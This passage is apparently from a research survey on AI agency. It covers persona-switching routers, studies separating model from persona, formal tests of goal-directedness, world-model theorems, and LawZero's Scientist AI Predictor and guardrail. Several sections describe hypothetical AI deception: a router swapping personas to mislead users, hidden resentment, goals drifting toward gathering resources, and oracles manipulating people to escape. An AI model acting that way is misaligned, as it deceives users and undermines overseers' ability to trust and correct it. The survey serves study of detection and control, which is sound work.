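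The router could produce a bad result even if none of the characters were bad. Suppose that a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers reward it for answering well in general but denying all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to make Alice lie, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Switching to Bob would also deceive the user, even though Bob would be telling the truth when he said he didn't know.

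A router could also learn to try out personas until it finds one that keeps the user talking. It would then be much like the invented recommender company, which ended up with narrow users although policy B had no goal. Marks and colleagues expect such a mechanism to be simple and to pursue something people could guess from the model's training. A commenter asked why it should stay simple as training grows, and one of the researchers agreed there could be many cases between a simple router and a full hidden agent.

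### What the model adds to a character

Two studies from autumn 2026 tried to separate a character's contribution from the model's. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) took 40 stories and scripts, stopped each a little past the middle, and had six language models play the characters from there, with nobody directing the plot. Each character had a detailed persona, with traits, relationships, private knowledge and goals.

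The researchers reran 3,846 decisions with consequences after removing the persona and leaving only the character's name, location and factual memories. A separate model then rated how hard the character pushed in each version on a five-step scale: yield, hold, press, oppose and cross a line. The steps that the persona called for were rated separately, without the rater seeing the action.

The characters stayed recognizable. In interviews during the stories, they averaged between 87 and 96 out of 100 for knowledge, relationships and traits. But only 7 of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved, whereas the human writers resolved the central conflict in 39 of the 40 original stories. Most often the characters kept their goals, avoided any irreversible step and waited. In one script, a secretary gets an offer that would save her cousin. She accepts it in the original, but with all six models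 she neither accepted nor refused it.

The detailed results cover the 2,824 decisions by characters who passed the interviews. In about three quarters of these decisions, the model without a persona already did something the persona would accept. In fewer than one in five, the persona both kept the character within its range and changed how forcefully the character acted. Where the persona and the model's default disagreed, the default was more often too timid than too forceful. When a persona called for crossing a line, for example by force or deception, the character did not go that far 20% of the time.

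Personas with high interview scores did not have a larger effect on the model's decisions. One character, who placed her own supremacy above any moral restraint, said so in every interview and scored perfectly, but backed down when the situation called for force. The model backed down in the same way without her persona. A faithful description of a character is therefore weak evidence of what an AI system will do, which matters to a manager who asks a system about its principles before giving it access to the bank account.

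The flat endings may be partly due to GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the world around the characters in every replay. This is less of a problem for the comparison of individual decisions, because the surroundings were the same with and without the persona. But that comparison doesn't reveal a hidden agent. Without the persona, the model behaves as it usually does after post-training, and Marks and colleagues identify that behaviour with the Assistant, so the cautious secretary may simply be the Assistant playing a role.

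Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, measured influence on others in a small social network whose members were all language models. They gave the models personas copied from AI accounts on a real site called Moltbook, then rotated the models so that the same persona ran on different ones. The baseline for influence was therefore the same persona running on another model.

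With two models in the network, the choice of model explained 10.2% of the variation in comments per post, and the persona explained 8.6%. With four models, the figures were 31.7% and 5.6%. Posts by the model gpt-oss-20b attracted about 1.4 times their fair share of comments. The same persona averaged 11.5 comments per post on gpt-oss-20b and 8.9 on Magistral-Small. A classifier could identify the model from the wording alone 92% of the time, and the persona 33% of the time.

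These were fairly small models, and each persona was only a name, a short biography and up to five old posts, so a character built by long training might matter more. The style of gpt-oss-20b seems to have drawn comments whichever persona it was playing, though nothing suggests that the model wanted attention. Someone who studied only the personas would have missed the model's influence, which was larger.

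### Goals that belong to no character

Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour in a network that has never learned to imitate characters. Networks that started from random settings have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games. Developers now also use extensive reinforcement learning to train language models, rewarding them for working programs, correct proofs and completed tasks. With enough of this training, a model might develop goals that do not belong to any character.

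Marks and colleagues give two reasons why personas could survive more post-training. Post-training may mostly bring out abilities a model already has. Adapting the machinery for simulating goal-directed people is also easier than building new machinery, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into both wings and flippers. The evidence on the first point is mixed. In one study, models struggled to learn ciphers rare in their pre-training data, but in another, small models learned to solve hard chess puzzles apparently from scratch. Marks and colleagues didn't find that their theory became less useful during 2025, when post-training grew considerably, though they call this an intuitive judgement.

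*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the theory for today's models but argues that it will fail for artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people. If a robot making coffee finds a baby in its way, its persona can affect which plans it thinks of and can make it reject kicking the baby aside. But reinforcement learning also improves the search for plans, and that search isn't part of anyone's character. A superintelligent system would also face choices that no one in its training data ever faced, so it would have to extrapolate from a character who was never superintelligent. Training on programming and mathematics is unlikely to extend that character's values the way a thoughtful person would extend their own.

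Commenters made three replies. The first was that people who enhanced their own intelligence would also have no wise, superintelligent example to follow, so the comparison is unfair unless someone specifies how they would enhance themselves. The second was that the motives training has strengthened will mostly persist, including any resentment that a weaker system had reason to hide, and that a model won't suddenly discover it is superintelligent and pick new goals. The third was that developers may only need a trustworthy AI researcher of roughly human ability, which could then help with its successors.

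The second reply is a good answer to the fear that goals will suddenly become arbitrary, but it doesn't rule out slow change. Daniel Kokotajlo raised that possibility by quoting the *AI 2027* scenario, which he co-wrote. In it, a model starts with the identity of an honest, helpful assistant. Training on long tasks gradually stretches what "honest" means, and habits that began as ways to be helpful, such as gathering resources, become goals in themselves. Kokotajlo would still call these the Assistant's goals, but he thinks the distinction between the Assistant and the model breaks down during this process.

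Measuring how goal-directed a model is would not show whether the goals belong to a persona or a hidden agent, because both could seek power in the same way. A commenter suggested an experiment on the Alice and Bob case that might help. Researchers would train a detector on the network's internal activity when the Assistant lies, then test whether it also triggers when a router swaps one honest persona for another. If it does not, a company that relies on such detectors could miss deception in which no character lies.

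## Tests for whether a system is an agent (2022 to 2026)

A detector for hidden goals is useful only if we can tell whether a system has goals at all. Nearly any behaviour fits some goal, so watching the system isn't enough. Since 2022 several groups have proposed formal tests. Other researchers have replied that no test can be neutral, because agency depends partly on how an observer chooses to describe a system.

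### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would have a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximize profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more careful with money. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

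Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability 0.9, and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it heads left, its chance is 0.30. An experimenter can then change one setting at a time and give the mouse enough trials to learn about the change. If the cheese is now usually on the left, the mouse should head left. If the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times out of four, it should also head left, and slide to the right. A clockwork mouse that always heads right would do as well as the real one before these changes, but it would fail the test.

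A further experiment distinguishes the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. Suppose the experimenter starts giving out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

Swapping the robot vacuum's motor wires was an informal version of this test. The four-line vacuum fails it, and the vacuum with a map passes. Kenton and colleagues think their test is better than comparing the length of a system's description as an agent with the length of its description as a device, because that method uses only what the system actually does and could wrongly classify the rock as an agent.

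The adaptation can happen in the process that creates a system instead of in the finished system. On this view, simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever creates them. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its designers together pass the test. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues count the training process of most reinforcement learning systems as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces. In the invented recommender example, policy B's table fails the agency test, but the company's ten-day test passes it because the company would have selected policy A if users had tired of sensational items.

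The test can also catch mistakes about which part of a system is pursuing a goal. Many learning systems combine an actor, which chooses actions, with a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor chooses the actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic is trained only to predict accurately. An analyst who treats the critic as the only agent will conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the world, even though the actor and critic together are pursuing reward.

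Another proposal aims to make recommenders safer by having them maximize the clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions, instead of actual clicks, so that changing those opinions would not raise their score. Kenton and colleagues argue that whether this works depends on how the model is built. If developers fit it to records of how people clicked after seeing recommendations, a change in how recommendations affect people would change the model, and therefore the recommender's policy. By their test, the recommender would still be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

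The procedure has known failures. For example, it treats a person and a robot that share a goal as one agent. It also relies on experiments that the system can learn about, which are easy to run in a simulation but much harder to run on an economy.

### Scoring a policy against a goal

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that the causal test needs someone to label certain variables as settings, such as how slippery the ice is, and others as ordinary events. Relabelling the variables can change the same mouse's classification from agent to non-agent. They also want a measure of degree instead of a yes-or-no answer. Following Dennett, they measure how much better one can predict a policy by assuming it pursues a given goal.

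In their version, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, the mouse can see where it is, and the mouse heads toward it 80% of the time. To score the mouse, they imagine a family of mice that pursue the cheese with different degrees of reliability and are otherwise as random as possible. A number β sets the reliability. At zero the imaginary mouse moves at random, and as β grows it heads for the cheese more and more consistently. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is

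MEG(π) = max over β of E[ Σ ( log π_β(d | o) − log(1/m) ) ].

Here π is the real policy, π_β is the imaginary one, o is what the mouse has observed, d is the move it makes, and m is the number of available moves. The sum covers all the mouse's decisions, and E is the average over what the real mouse does.

The imaginary mouse that best predicts the real one also heads for the cheese 80% of the time. Its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log 0.5 = −0.69 for a coin toss. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two moves, and one that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because avoiding it that often is no more likely to be an accident than heading for it that often.

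Doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged, and no system can score above zero for an outcome it can't affect. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it must be at least as goal-directed about tomorrow as about next week. This should help anyone testing for long-term goals, because they don't have to wait a week to find evidence.

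The measure was tested on a small grid where a system has to reach a goal square without being blown off a cliff. When the goal was a single square, the best policy scored 37.8 for that goal. When reaching any of three squares counted as success, the best policy scored only 16.8. More policies succeed at an easier task, so success is weaker evidence that the system is pursuing the goal. But when the algorithm searched for the goal that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The policy always went to the nearest squares, so its behaviour looked aimed at only those.

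The score and the causal test can disagree. Suppose an observer suspects that the invented recommender has a goal concerning users' interests after ten days. While a user is still broad, policy B chooses exactly as a system with the goal of narrowing users would, and each choice adds 0.69 to its score. Once the user is narrow, B's choices no longer affect the user's interests and add nothing, so its expected score is about 2.2. Policy A chooses as a system with the goal of keeping users broad would. Its users stay broad, so all ten of its choices count and it scores 6.9. But both policies are fixed tables that wouldn't change if their items affected people differently, so neither is an agent by the causal test.

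MacDermott and colleagues describe the score as a measure of evidence, and the example shows why that reading is right. They acknowledge that the score depends on the situations a system meets, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they start with different moves. It also depends on which outcomes the observer chooses to measure. Any policy that makes no random choices gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, which is the trick behind Shah's construction. The goal therefore has to concern something other than the system's own actions, so scoring a language model against the text it writes would reveal very little.

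### What an observer has to choose

Before applying either test, an observer has to make choices that the system doesn't determine. Abel and colleagues, who compared the broken thermostat with a rock rolling downhill, sort these choices into four kinds and call a full set a reference frame.

The observer has to decide where the system ends. A person who feels the way with a stick can be said to end at the hand or at the tip of the stick. The observer also has to choose causal variables to say where an action comes from. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, an observer who leaves out the ball could call the fall the wall's action, but including the ball shows that the source is outside the wall. Kenton and colleagues had already accepted that their own test depends on the choice of variables. If the observer leaves out a system's actual goal, whatever leads to it will look like the goal.

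The observer also needs a standard for what counts as a meaningful goal, since otherwise everything would have one. Finally, the observer must decide what counts as adaptation. One observer may accept any change in what a system does, while another may say that a fixed rule never adapts, because it always gives the same output for the same input.

Suppose a chatbot pays invoices for its customers, and the bank redesigns its website so that the button that used to send a payment now cancels it. The table shows three ways to describe the chatbot.

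| | Weights alone | Model plus scaffold | The company's whole training loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The network, with text going in and probabilities coming out | The network with its instructions, notes and tools | The developers, their data and scoring, and each new model |
| Causal variables | The text so far and the next token | Button presses, notices from the bank and paid invoices | Changes to the training and the scores that follow |
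| Possible goal | Predicting the next token | Getting the invoice paid | Better scores, or more customers |
| What counts as adaptation | A change in the weights | Trying another way after a failure | Releasing a model that behaves differently |
| After the redesign | The same text gives the same probabilities | It may read the cancellation notice and find the new button | The next model learns to use the new button |
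| An agent by the causal test? | No | Yes, if it reliably finds the button | Yes |

In the middle column, the answer can depend on the last choice. Two people can agree about every button press and every number in the network and still disagree about whether the chatbot adapted. The weights never changed, so someone who requires a change in the weights will say that the chatbot merely received different text, while someone who judges by the invoices will say that it adapted.

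A claim about agency can be wrong even if it depends on the frame. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, and it is possible to be wrong about either. Once the four choices are fixed, anyone can check whether the chatbot still gets invoices paid after the redesign. Abel and colleagues don't yet have a mathematical definition of a frame or a formal proof of their claim, and they say it is unclear how to pick a frame. One option they mention is to pick the one that predicts or explains the most. Someone who wants control may have a different reason to choose. A customer who needs to stop the payments tonight should look at the middle column and revoke the chatbot's access to the bank. If the same fault keeps coming back in new models, it makes more sense to look at the training loop.

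### Two replies about objectivity

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows how well a system fits the model someone has chosen for it.

Some of the examples used against MEG are less damaging than they seem. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse looking for cheese can't be told apart from one wandering about, and every behaviour gets a MEG score of zero. That is a reasonable score when there is no evidence to find.

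Their point about detail is much harder to answer. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. An experimenter can separate any two of these, for example by swapping the cheese for another filling food, but the list of possible goals is endless. The invoice chatbot raises the same problem. "Get the invoice paid" and "make the invoice show as paid" predict the same behaviour until somebody finds a way to do one without the other.

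They also add a second mouse. If the two compete for the cheese and move at the same time, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the diagrams behind the MEG score don't allow such circular dependencies. Game theory methods can handle them, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions, which is a practical problem for anyone who wants to score a team of AI agents.

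Looking inside a network may not help either, since different networks can pursue the same goal in different ways. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, but classifiers trained to identify the task from a network's raw weights did no better than chance. This is rather weak evidence, because raw weights are about the hardest part of a network to interpret, and researchers have found meaningful directions in the internal activity of language models. Rajcic and Søgaard prefer to run systems in realistic simulations and record what they do under different constraints, without first deciding what their goals are. They don't object to goal scores as one tool among others, provided that people state the assumptions behind them.

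*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* takes the opposite side. It complains that frame-dependence turns agency into a property of the observer's perspective, and proposes a condition that one could measure in the system itself. It sorts systems into three classes:

- Class I systems react to the present input and have no memory.
- Class II systems have a memory, but the rule that combines it with new input stays fixed.
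- Class III systems change the rule itself as a result of their own activity.

A Class III system produces the output Rₜ = Tₜ(Iₜ) from the input Iₜ, then updates its rule by Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ). A system must be in Class III to be an agent, but that alone is not enough.

The paper illustrates this with simulated devices driven by a regular wave. For a simple thermostatic switch, plotting output against input gives two fixed lines. For a memristor, an electronic component whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through it, the plot is a loop that repeats unchanged. The loop is a sign of memory. When the researchers add a slow mechanism that adjusts the memristor's sensitivity to recent activity, the loop drifts.

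Two laboratories would measure the same drift, but it is less clear whether the drift shows a changing rule. The adjustable memristor has two extra quantities that change according to fixed equations. If we count these as part of its memory, its rule never changes and it belongs in Class II. Any Class III system can be reclassified in the same way, because G stays fixed. Deciding where memory ends and the rule begins is the same choice we faced with adaptation. A chatbot that keeps notes would be in Class II if the notes are memory and in Class III if they are part of its rule. The hierarchy is still useful for comparing systems, but someone has to make that choice first.

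### What a capable policy has to contain

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that a policy that is good enough at many multi-step goals must encode a predictive model of its surroundings. The result applies whether or not anyone calls the system an agent. The world model in the theorem is an estimate of the transition probabilities T(s, a, s′) that appear in a POMDP. People also use the term loosely, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists meanings that range from video generators to learned simulators.

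The theorem assumes that:

- the world has a finite number of states, its rules don't change, and it is possible to get from any state to any other;
- the system always sees the current state, has at least two actions and makes no random choices;
- the policy takes a goal as one of its inputs;
- for every goal of up to n successive steps, including goals of the form "do this or that", the policy succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible policy.

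The proof gives a procedure for recovering the model from the system's choices. Suppose a robot vacuum's wheels slip on a rug, so its attempts to move right succeed with a probability we don't know. We give the vacuum a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can beep first and then succeed at most k times in ten attempts to move right, or it can flash its light first and then succeed more than k times. It has to make the ten attempts either way, so it can't improve its odds after it beeps or flashes. Its first action therefore shows which alternative is more likely.

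If the true probability is 0.7, the chance of at most six successes is 0.35, so for k = 6 the vacuum should flash. The chance of at most seven is 0.62, so for k = 7 it should beep. The switch comes at seven out of ten, which gives an estimate of 0.7. More attempts give a finer estimate. Repeating the procedure for every state and action recovers the whole model from the vacuum's behavior, without inspecting its internals.

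For a transition with true probability P, the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.7 and goals of up to 1,000 steps, a perfect policy determines the probability to within about 0.02. A policy that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one still determines it to within about 0.065. For a rare event with P = 0.001, however, a perfect policy for goals of the same length allows an error of 0.0014, which is more than the probability itself. A system could therefore be very capable and still have learned nothing about an accident that happens once in a thousand tries.

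Richens and colleagues tested a simplified recipe in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every system they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's last assumption. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the goals the systems had learned to handle.

The theorem does not extend to short-sighted systems. If a policy is optimal only for goals that its very next action must achieve, its choices place no useful limit on any transition probability. They can show that one action is more likely to work than another, but not how likely either is. The theorem also doesn't cover a service with one narrow task, such as Drexler's translator, because it applies only to policies that accept many different goals.

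This result is firmer than the older ones, which let us assign contrived beliefs to almost any system. The new procedure recovers the actual probabilities in the world, and a policy that hadn't learned them in some form could not meet the performance standard. Richens and colleagues present the result as an answer to Rodney Brooks, who argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't need internal representations because the world is its own best model.

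*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The policy may make random choices and see only part of the state, as long as it succeeds more than half as often as the best possible policy. Below that level, the vacuum could toss a coin to choose between beeping and flashing, and its choices would reveal nothing.

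The extension to partial observation covers even worlds in which every state looks the same. It works because the goals refer to the real states and have no deadline. After the first action, the system can act at random and will eventually make all the required attempts, even if it can't detect that it has. It still needs the odds to choose the first action well. Cifuentes points out that if the goals refer only to what the system observes, an optimal system need not model the underlying world at all. This limits how far the result applies to a system that developers train on reports, test results or ratings, since it may learn how to get good reports without learning all the facts behind them.

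The theorem changes what it means to call a system a "mere" policy. The four-line vacuum is a mere policy, since it takes no goals as input and its table contains almost nothing about slippery rugs. A table that could handle any long errand in any order would have to be enormous, and anyone who had it could work out a map of the flat from its entries. Calling that system a policy would still be correct, but it would leave out the most useful fact about it, that it contains the information needed to plan for goals nobody has tried yet.

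As Richens and colleagues explicitly say, the theorem doesn't show that the system uses this information to plan. It also doesn't show that the system has goals of its own, since in the theorem somebody else always supplies them. If the recipe could be made to work on large systems, people could use the extracted model to check a proposed plan's effects before letting anything carry it out. They would still have to find out separately what the system does when nobody has given it a goal.

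## Predictors trained to have no stake in outcomes (2025 to 2026)

A system can contain the information needed to plan for almost any goal without having a goal of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build a very capable AI, called Scientist AI, that is designed to remain without goals of its own. His team first set out the plan in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to carry it out. Scientist AI's main component, the Predictor, takes a statement such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns the probability that the statement is true.

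Bengio models the Predictor on physics. A good enough simulation of falling bodies would show where an apple will land, and the result wouldn't depend on who was sitting under the tree. Janus made a similar comparison for language models, but those models also learn to imitate the people who wrote their training data. Bengio wants the Predictor to forecast what a liar would say without ever imitating the liar.

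### Three pillars of agency

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, divide agency into three parts, which they call pillars:

- Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send email and run code.
- Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal.
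- Intelligence is the ability to learn, remember and reason.

Intelligence, affordances and preferences are each a matter of degree. LawZero wants as much intelligence as possible and very little of the other two. Even a very intelligent system with strong preferences can't affect the world without affordances, and a system has no reason to use its affordances toward any particular end if it has no preferences.

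"Preference" has a technical meaning here. A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs, trained only to fit the evidence, has no preference for either animal. If its developers double the penalty for mislabelling cats, it will start labelling ambiguous animals as cats, and by this definition it now has a preference. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) defined an agent as something that achieves its goals robustly, despite chance and even opponents. This definition is closer to the test of changed circumstances.

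### From claims to facts about who said what

LawZero's first step, which it calls contextualization, is to rewrite the training data. Suppose a flat-earth group's website states in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upward. The rewritten record reports that the group stated this, and when, which is true even though the claim is false. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reserves plain statements of fact for direct measurements, the output of computer programs and proven results. Almost everything else is recorded as something somebody said.

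As a result, if the internet filled up with posts claiming the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model would become more likely to repeat the claim, while the Predictor would mainly learn about the people posting. Users can also ask the Predictor separately whether someone would say X and whether X is true.

Few records have the plain factual form, so the Predictor has to learn to use it in another way. A second learned component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved facts that might account for a record, and these must always include the truth of the claim itself. If a company states that its product is safe, one possible explanation is that the product is safe, and another is that the company wants to sell it. The Predictor assigns probabilities to these explanations, and training favours those that fit the rest of the data.

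The target of training is the Bayesian posterior:

Q(y | x) ≈ P₀(y | x, D)

Here Q is the Predictor's estimate, y is the statement, x is the context supplied with it, D is the fixed dataset, and P₀ is a broad starting assumption about how the world might work.

So far Bengio and colleagues have given requirements for contextualization but not a finished algorithm. It is also uncertain whether the network will represent "X is true" with that meaning or a similar one, such as "careful people would accept X". They argue that truth is the simpler explanation, because a single fact can account for measurements, translations and the statements of many unrelated people. When asked, Bengio named this problem as the hardest part of the programme. He had arguments that the meanings shouldn't drift but could not rule out that they would.

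### Training that ignores consequences

LawZero calls the second step consequence invariance. The Predictor learns only from the fixed dataset, and training may not reward it for the actual or expected effects of its answers on the world. Developers may not even choose between two trained versions by checking which one's published forecasts came true. But they can add those results to a later dataset as ordinary records and train a new Predictor on it.

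A forecasting company could easily break the last rule. It would naturally compare two versions by last year's results and keep the better one. If customers act on the forecasts, this comparison can select a version that makes them more predictable, as the ten-day test could with the hypothetical recommender.

Bengio and colleagues also express consequence invariance as a symmetry. In their example, a marker moves along a line, one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals whatever probability the Predictor announces, as long as that is between 25% and 75%. Every such forecast is accurate, so accuracy alone would leave the Predictor free to steer. But left and right are mirror images, and the symmetry requires

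Q(right | position z) = 1 − Q(right | position −z).

A Predictor that outputs 70% at position 3 must therefore output 30% at position −3. To steer the marker toward position 5, it would have to output more than 50% at both positions, but the symmetry means the two probabilities must add up to 100%. It can still steer toward position 0, because pushing left from 3 and right from −3 is symmetrical. The protection therefore depends on how many symmetries the real situation has, which Bengio and colleagues don't analyse.

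They prove that the exact posterior has this symmetry. A half-trained network will make lopsided mistakes, so they require only that the training process be neutral. They leave for later the question of how the formal symmetry relates to the simpler rule against rewarding consequences. The simpler rule may not be enough, since Krueger and colleagues found that a standard learning algorithm set to ignore all future reward still often acted as if future reward counted.

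### The guardrail

The third part is a scaffold between the Predictor and its users. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold asks the Predictor how likely a harm specified by the designers is if the answer goes out, and how likely it is if the answer stays back. The added risk is

log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld,

where the log-odds of a probability p is log(p ÷ (1 − p)). If the added risk reaches a threshold, the scaffold returns "noprediction" instead of a number.

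In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that telling the user this would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, releasing it would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, so the scaffold withholds the answer.

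The guardrail's rule does refer to consequences. Bengio and colleagues accept this because people wrote the rule and can read it. The comparison also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which isn't always true. A doctor who gets no answer about a drug interaction may have to guess.

### What the safety bound covers

The guardrail relies on the Predictor's estimates of harm. A Predictor that acquired a goal could underestimate the harm of answers that served that goal. The main theorem in "Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor", which LawZero announced in July 2026, puts an upper limit on the chance that training produces such a Predictor.

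A Predictor counts as dangerous if its answers, even behind the guardrail, raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. Imagine sorting all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their training error. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. Let C be the most by which training multiplies that share in any band. Then, at every step of training,

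probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The proof is that, within each band, the dangerous share after training is at most C × R, so the average over all the bands is too. The bound depends on the sizes of R and C, and nobody can calculate either directly.

The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that slowly damages 100 initially healthy users. The Predictor would have to miss the danger at perhaps 100 critical moments for each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. In his talk, Bengio made a similar calculation for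 the board game Go. If one move in a hundred is good enough and a game takes a hundred moves, random play wins with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰⁰.

These numbers depend heavily on independence, which the theorem doesn't assume and which seems unlikely here. Suppose that 1% of the Predictors in a band have a single blind spot, such as underrating the harm that flattery does. Each might then miss all 10,000 moments for the same reason, so the dangerous share would be close to 1%. Bengio and colleagues agree that such a systematic misunderstanding would be dangerous, but they expect it to be rare and to conflict with other things the Predictor has to get right.

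The argument for a small C is that training has no signal pointing toward dangerous Predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. With such a signal, training can easily find policies that are extremely rare among random ones, as it does in Go when developers reward wins. Belrose and Pope pointed out that counting alone would also suggest that a network can't learn to add. A small R is therefore not very reassuring without evidence about C.

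The safety case needs two further conditions. The data and the starting assumptions must not have been chosen to steer the result, and the exact posterior, used with the guardrail, must be safe over a whole deployment. Checking answers one at a time doesn't guarantee safety over a deployment. If each of 500 answers multiplied the odds of harm by 1.01, each might pass the check, but together they could multiply the odds by about 145.

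The theorem also defines danger relative to the posterior, not the real world. If the data contain no evidence that a chemical is poisonous, a Predictor that labels it harmless can still count as safe. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, hostile queries, groups of interacting Predictors, and agents built around a Predictor. A weaker result, which does not rely on their argument about C, is that enough computing power brings the Predictor close to the posterior and makes it as safe as the posterior. That result does not cover the intermediate versions produced during training.

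### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Bank runs are a harder case. Suppose that announcing a probability of at least 50% frightens depositors and makes a run 90% likely, while announcing anything lower calms them and makes it 10% likely. Forecasts of 90% and 10% are then both accurate once depositors read them. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, a 2023 paper, calls such a forecast a fixed point. The expected squared error is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for both, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either, but whoever chooses between them largely decides whether the bank has a run.

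Suppose the frightening forecast makes a run 99% likely. Announcing 0.99 then has an expected error of about 0.01, compared with 0.09 for announcing 0.1. Developers who trained a system on the results of its published forecasts would teach it to cause the panic, because the panic is easier to predict. LawZero compares this to a footballer who predicts defeat and then loses the match on purpose.

Researchers had already met the problem in work on question-answering oracles. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assumed an extremely intelligent oracle that wants to escape and knows an answer that would get people to release it. They proposed hiding a small fraction of answers from everyone and having an automatic system score each hidden answer against what then happens. The oracle gets no reward for its other answers and is switched off before anyone reads them. It therefore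 does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that this is because the actual world no longer affects the oracle's reward. A later design, in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), gets the same effect without hiding real answers by having the oracle plan as if its answer were hidden.

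Armstrong and O'Rourke tried their remedy on 26 invented companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A small network learned to predict almost perfectly what the companies would earn if no one read its forecasts, but those forecasts were still wrong when people did read them. For example, if a company would have earned 6 with the forecast unread, the network predicted 6, and the company earned 7.8 when people read it. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

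In the bank example, the remedy removes the oracle's incentive to manipulate people, but its forecasts still influence them. If a run is 20% likely when nobody publishes a forecast, the oracle announces 20%, depositors relax, and the probability falls to 10%. If a run is 60% likely without a forecast, the oracle announces 60%, depositors panic, and the probability rises to 90%, even though the oracle has no stake in a run. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that the oracle answers the wrong question, because someone who reads a forecast is never in the world where nobody reads it.

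In LawZero's version of the remedy, the Predictor is trained on questions of the form "if you were to answer q, how likely would the run be?", for many possible announcements q. In the bank example, it should return 10% for every q below 50% and 90% for the rest. The Predictor has nothing to choose, because each question supplies the announcement.

The scaffold then has to choose by a written rule that people can inspect. One rule that Bengio and colleagues allow is to choose the fixed point with less predicted harm, which here means announcing 10%. Sometimes there is no fixed point. If a warning of at least 50% led regulators to rescue the bank and cut the risk to 10%, while a lower forecast left it at 90%, every forecast would be wrong. Under the rule, the scaffold would then announce 50%, which gives the smallest error, 40 percentage points. Such a warning may be the most useful forecast,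 since people who ask about a danger usually hope to prevent it.

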